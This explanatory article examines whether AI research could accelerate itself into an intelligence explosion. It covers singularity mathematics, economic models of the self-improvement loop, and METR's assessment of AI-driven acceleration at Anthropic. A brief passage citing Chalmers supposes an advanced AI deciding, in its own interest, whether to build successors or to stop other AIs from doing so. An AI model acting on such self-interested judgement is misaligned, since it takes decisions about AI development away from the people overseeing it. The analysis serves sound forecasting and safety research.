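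To get a singularity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each new system works twice as fast as the last, so that the next rounds take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The times add up like this:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Infinitely many generations fit into two years. If capability keeps growing without limit over those generations, it becomes infinite at month 24. Adding a single unit each generation would be enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar process in 1985. If the generations instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, with the nth lasting 12/n months, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity.

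Suppose no round can take less than a month, perhaps because training and testing a model always takes that long. The first four rounds are unchanged and end at 22.5 months. The fifth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every round after it. By month 24, the process has completed five generations instead of infinitely many.

If each generation doubles capability, the system reaches 16 times its original level after 22.5 months and then doubles every month. This is ordinary exponential growth, but it multiplies capability by 4,096 each year. If each generation only adds a fixed amount, growth from then on is linear. A minimum generation time therefore prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but progress can still be fast.

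Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. They vary widely across AI research. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better way to train models takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fast improvements cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out if nothing else changed. Ord finds it particularly plausible that growth will accelerate while AI takes over research and the generation time falls, then continue as a steady but much faster exponential, and finally level off.

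His analysis also implies that a singularity would be hard to recognise while it is happening. Suppose some measure of AI, A, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than any exponential and looks like the beginning of an explosion, but A remains finite at every date.

Small errors in r cause a similar problem. With k = 1, A after five years is about 132 if r is 0.99 and about 169 if r is 1.01. Both are fairly close to the 148 given by exponential growth, and current measures of AI are much too rough to distinguish them reliably. Yet only the second curve goes to infinity, in year 100. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from growth measured over a limited period. Falling generation times would be useful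 additional evidence, and he suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report theirs.

### What the infinity means

Ord isn't sure whether anyone working on these models believes that capability will really become infinite. Physicists often take an infinity in a model as a sign that the model stops applying before that point and that something it leaves out takes over. The 1960 population model, for example, captured a real pattern in the data, but the number of people could never become infinite. The pattern therefore had to end by the date the model gave for the infinity, at the latest.

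A model in which AI capability becomes infinite after two years should be read the same way. It can't be right about the whole two years, but it might be right about most of them, and capability could rise by a factor of thousands in that time. With r = 1.5, A is 400 after 1.9 years and 40,000 after 1.99. If a ceiling stops growth at 400, the model will have been accurate for 95% of the two years. Critics who point out that nothing in nature grows to infinity have shown that the explosion must end, but not that it will end early.

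Some quantities can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a system makes mistakes on 10% of its tasks, and the rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per mistake rises from 10 to 20 after five months and to 100 after nine. After ten months it is infinite, but only because the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. METR's time horizon is similar. If it became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or to do anything the test leaves out.

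### The two sets of requirements

A singularity is a process, so most of what it requires beyond human-level AI concerns what happens from one generation of AI systems to the next.

| | Human-level AI | A singularity in Good's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Roughly the full range of intellectual work | AI research at a level beyond the best people, with other abilities improving alongside it |
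| Method | Any that works, including copying a brain | One that people or machines can extend past human level |
| Cost | One working system, even an expensive one | Copies cheap enough to add greatly to the supply of researchers |
| Returns | No requirement | Each improvement speeds up the next by more than rising difficulty slows it down |
| Other inputs | Enough computing to train and run the system | Chips, power and experiments that keep pace, or progress that needs few of them |
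| Time per generation | No requirement | Much shorter than today's, and shrinking to zero for a literal infinity |
| Room for improvement | None above human level | A ceiling far above it |
| Willingness | Somebody wants to build it | Nobody stops the process, including the machines |

Chalmers thinks a singularity is most likely to fail at the last row. Governments might forbid further development, and an AI+ might decide that creating a more capable successor was against its own interests. To the reply that a single AI+ determined to build successors would be enough, Chalmers accepts that this may be true if it is the first AI+, but otherwise other AI+ systems might be able to stop it.

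The rows on returns, other inputs and generation time seem at least as uncertain to me. Good's argument assumes favourable answers to all three, but human-level AI could exist for decades without them, for example if each successor system took two years to train.

A singularity doesn't need everything in the middle column either. An AI that was superb at designing and testing other AI systems, but couldn't tidy a kitchen or give sound legal advice, would not be human-level. It could still start the process, and its successors might acquire the missing abilities.

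## Is AI research already accelerating itself?

Since October 2025, Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the best outside evidence suggests that most of the change is due to help from AI. For the acceleration to be self-sustaining, progress would have to keep speeding up even with a fixed number of people and chips. In September 2026, a group of researchers estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement was about 60% as strong as that would require. But the estimate relies on numbers that companies rarely publish, and a plausible change to one of them would reverse the conclusion that AI's contribution falls short.

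### The loop and its threshold

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues made the estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They describe a loop in which better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same amount of computing, and that model then helps to find better algorithms. They measure algorithms by their efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs only half as much computing to reach the same capability.

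The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities. With outside inputs held fixed, progress keeps speeding up if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is λ/β in Jones's growth model. Research effort combines staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI assistants. Cunningham and his colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1.

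For the third quantity, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

Nobody has measured the second quantity, so they calculated how large it would have to be to sustain the pace of growth, and found that each additional ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles and the next model therefore scores 4.5 points higher. At about 15% per point, research effort roughly doubles. With a return of 1, that is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate, because ideas have become harder to find. Above 15%, growth accelerates. At 9% per point, effort rises by only about 47%, and growth slows unless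 the company adds people or chips.

### Where the 9% comes from

The calculation behind the 9% figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher. In April 2026, Anthropic published a survey alongside Claude Mythos Preview in which its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

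Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, the claim means Anthropic would gain as much from its AI systems as from having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The article considers this very unlikely.

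The table shows how the result changes with the size of the gain. The first two rows cover the range METR found when it surveyed technical workers about their own productivity.

| Total productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% |
| 2 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 9% |
| about 9 times | 15% (the threshold) |

Another reason to think 9% is too high is that staff are only one input to research, so making them four times as productive raises total research effort by less than four times. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could write useful programs. The current gain per point could therefore be above the average, and Cunningham and his colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration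 in the near future.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.5-fold annual growth for pre-training at the largest scale. For all the methods that go into a model, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold annual growth, and Ho later estimated tenfold. If research effort still triples each year, these figures give quite different thresholds.

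| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold figure, 9% is already above the threshold. But if research effort has been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises from 15% to about 23%. Cunningham and his colleagues call their calculation very rough, and it seems best to conclude from it that the loop is somewhere near the threshold, probably below it.

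The calculation also leaves out money. A company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips, which improve its next model. This loop is slower because chips and power stations take time to build. But it could accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research and the amount of hardware stopped growing. They define the return to research as the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research done so far. If the return is above 1, each doubling of software comes faster than the last.

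In their illustration, AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. It starts with one researcher, each researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, so progress speeds up even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

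Their estimates of the return come from fields in which people have measured both software progress and the growth of research:

- computer chess: 0.8
- linear programming (a standard method for planning problems): 1.1
- image recognition: 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4
- learning by trial and error from limited data: 1.6
- solving logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems: 3.5

A rougher calculation for algorithms in general gives a return of about 4. Eth and Davidson put most weight on image recognition, then adjust upwards. They think improvements after the main training might double the return, and new abilities, which efficiency measures miss, might double it again. Their best guess is 1 to 4.

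These adjustments are largely judgement, and so is the downward one Eth and Davidson make for fixed hardware, which lowers their guess to between 0.5 and 2. In all the historical data, researchers had more computing every year, and some of the progress may have come from the extra experiments it allowed.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At the low end of that range, a return of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so software is 8 times better after 7 months and 16 times better after 15. At the high end, a return of 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into three and a half months. Something would stop the process before then, such as the time it takes to train a model, which Ord treats as a separate limit. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain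 to shorten training. If efficiency rose thirtyfold, for example, they could train a model with ten times the effective computing in a third of the time.

Progress could also come in spurts. AI might quickly improve the parts of AI research where a computer can check each attempt, and then reach a limit. If the low-level code for a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, research can't make that code more than twice as fast. Cunningham and his colleagues expect spurts of this kind, which would look like the start of an intelligence explosion while they lasted.

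### Can more thinking replace more chips?

A large number of AI researchers would be of limited use if every idea needed a large experiment and the number of chips was fixed. Their effect on progress depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra research labour can make up for scarce computing, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

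Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well computing can substitute for researchers from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

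When the price of computing fell by 1% relative to wages, computing per employee rose by about 2.6%. This estimated elasticity of substitution (2.58) would allow an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

But researchers may need experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of −0.10 when they counted experiments near the frontier instead of raw computing. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if each advance made the next so much easier that human researchers could cause one without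 AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and nobody outside the companies knows how much computing went to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. Their second model then controls for training compute, which leaves only the number of employees to explain and makes the model a weak basis for a conclusion about experiments.

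The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second estimate.

Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, more efficient algorithms also make the best model effectively larger, so an experiment near the frontier still takes the same share of the chips. The disagreement is therefore about how far researchers can trust small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained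 with less than a thousandth as much computing. This is some evidence that small experiments can be trusted, but predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than finding out whether a new design works.

Gundlach and his colleagues also found that many past algorithmic advances helped large models much more than small ones. If this is true of algorithms in general, AI researchers with fixed hardware would soon run out of improvements that they had enough computing power to exploit. Alternatively, people may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and would have found others if computing power had stayed fixed.

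### What the companies report

AI companies could supply much of the missing data, but they mostly publish figures that are easy to collect and hard to interpret. Anthropic says that the lines of code each engineer added to its software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated productivity from this figure by assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him. His assumption seems generous, because a language model may write 200 lines where an engineer would have written 50.

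Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement by comparing its decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. On optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, recent models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but the models still usually fail at complex debugging.

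OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company presumably finds the models useful, but the figure measures how much compute they use, not the results they produce. Using AI for research also takes up chips that could otherwise train models or run experiments.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Ramez Naam and the commentator Theo Jaffee both cite OpenAI's data on research tasks as evidence that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and not even all of those. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

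Surveys of staff are the weakest evidence, though companies have relied on them in official documents. In February 2026, Anthropic used one to support its conclusions about the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it.

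### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic then let METR look for such an acceleration. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, including benchmark results for unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' worth of progress in one year. METR also considered other evidence and settled on "around twice" the earlier rate for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

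METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's pace of progress rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old level. Staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

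This is much better evidence than a company's own account, since METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and reached its own conclusions. But other researchers can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

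The published figures have weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the speedup look larger. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic sped up more than its competitors, or that its earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

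Employees gave far higher figures in informal polls. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At the threshold of 15% per point, productivity doubles every five points. If the newer model scores fewer than five points above Mythos 5, these answers would put Anthropic past the threshold.

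METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. Staff say they are 12 times as productive, but the company is moving only twice as fast. Either the staff are exaggerating or something else, such as the supply of chips, is limiting research, and both explanations make an imminent intelligence explosion less likely.

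Anthropic's estimates have been rising. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares a speed-up of at least 1.5× in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 with about 1.7× for Claude Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9×. These are not independent measurements, so they may not show three steps in an acceleration. METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku because it included newer, unreleased models.

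The company was slower to say so in public. In a risk report that August, it wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below 2, in which the company added that a higher figure seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, even though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial.

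The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that definition, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already met it.

### A faster pace or a rising one?

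Coding agents might double the pace of research without raising it further. In an intelligence explosion, the pace would keep rising, to three times the original rate, then five, then ten.

One year of data can't clearly distinguish these. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. Those models do make a single jump less likely, but a permanent change to a faster, steady rate would look much the same so far.

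Anthropic's inputs were also growing throughout. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who observed that the company's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding doesn't fully answer them. It rules out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the change, but training compute was still growing, and AI researchers need chips of their own. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if all of this growth stopped, but no leading company has tested this.

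METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, computing or data. But its staff changed their minds several times during the investigation and are not confident in the answer, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Sceptics and believers

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and his colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Different views about productivity could explain the gap. If AI had made Anthropic's engineers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 ECI points, instead of four times, the same formula would also require a loop roughly five to ten times stronger.

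Naam wrote in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report is evidence against this, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't refute his claim about the strength of the loop, since AI could double the pace of research and still leave the loop below the threshold. That claim would be much harder to defend if the pace kept rising while a company's staff and computing grew slowly. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and says he could be making the same mistake.

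According to *Noahpinion*'s summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. This is probably right, and a good reason to doubt that progress would continue at its present rate on a fixed budget. But, like Thorstad's version of the argument, it counts against an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than AI's contribution to the research. If each unit of progress became less expensive as AI took over more of the work, that would be evidence against their argument.

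Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI models will improve at AI research as they have at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and he says a model has now solved, in 88 hours, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. He argues that AI research also rewards great persistence and contains many easy discoveries that nobody has had time to make. Sceptics who extrapolated from the models' early mathematics would have been too pessimistic.

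But a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. Patel's comparison therefore seems strongest for tasks such as speeding up code, and weakest for the design of large models. It would look much less convincing if AI kept improving at research problems that take little time and computing power to score, but contributed little to the methods behind the next generation of models. According to McCandlish's account of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

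Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports on a study in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an explosion, and 20 considered it a severe and urgent risk. An expert can, however, agree that an explosion could happen and still think it unlikely. METR's findings surprised some specialists, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, several forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, among them Paul Christiano, who called for a pause in development.

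Better measurements could narrow the disagreement considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI assistants, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model helps researchers. For example, a company could give some teams a model that scores five points higher than the other teams' model, while giving all teams equal computing. At the 15% threshold, the first group's output would be about twice as high. If it were only 50% higher, the gain would be about 8% per point, close to the present estimate.

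### What exactly would accelerate?

To accelerate its own research, AI needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and his colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and distinguish them from the broad ones that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not. AI might improve quickly at programming, mathematics and computational chemistry, where a computer can check the results, but slowly at work that depends on taste, physical experience or years in the same job.

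On this account, the ECI could rise ever faster without a singularity in Good's sense. METR's conclusion about "well-specified tasks" is limited in the same way, since it would also fit an AI that doubles the speed of software research but still can't learn a job the way an employee does.

A narrow acceleration could also broaden quickly if it closed the gap in continual learning. Cunningham and his colleagues suggest that a system devoted to improving benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to update its own weights while in use.
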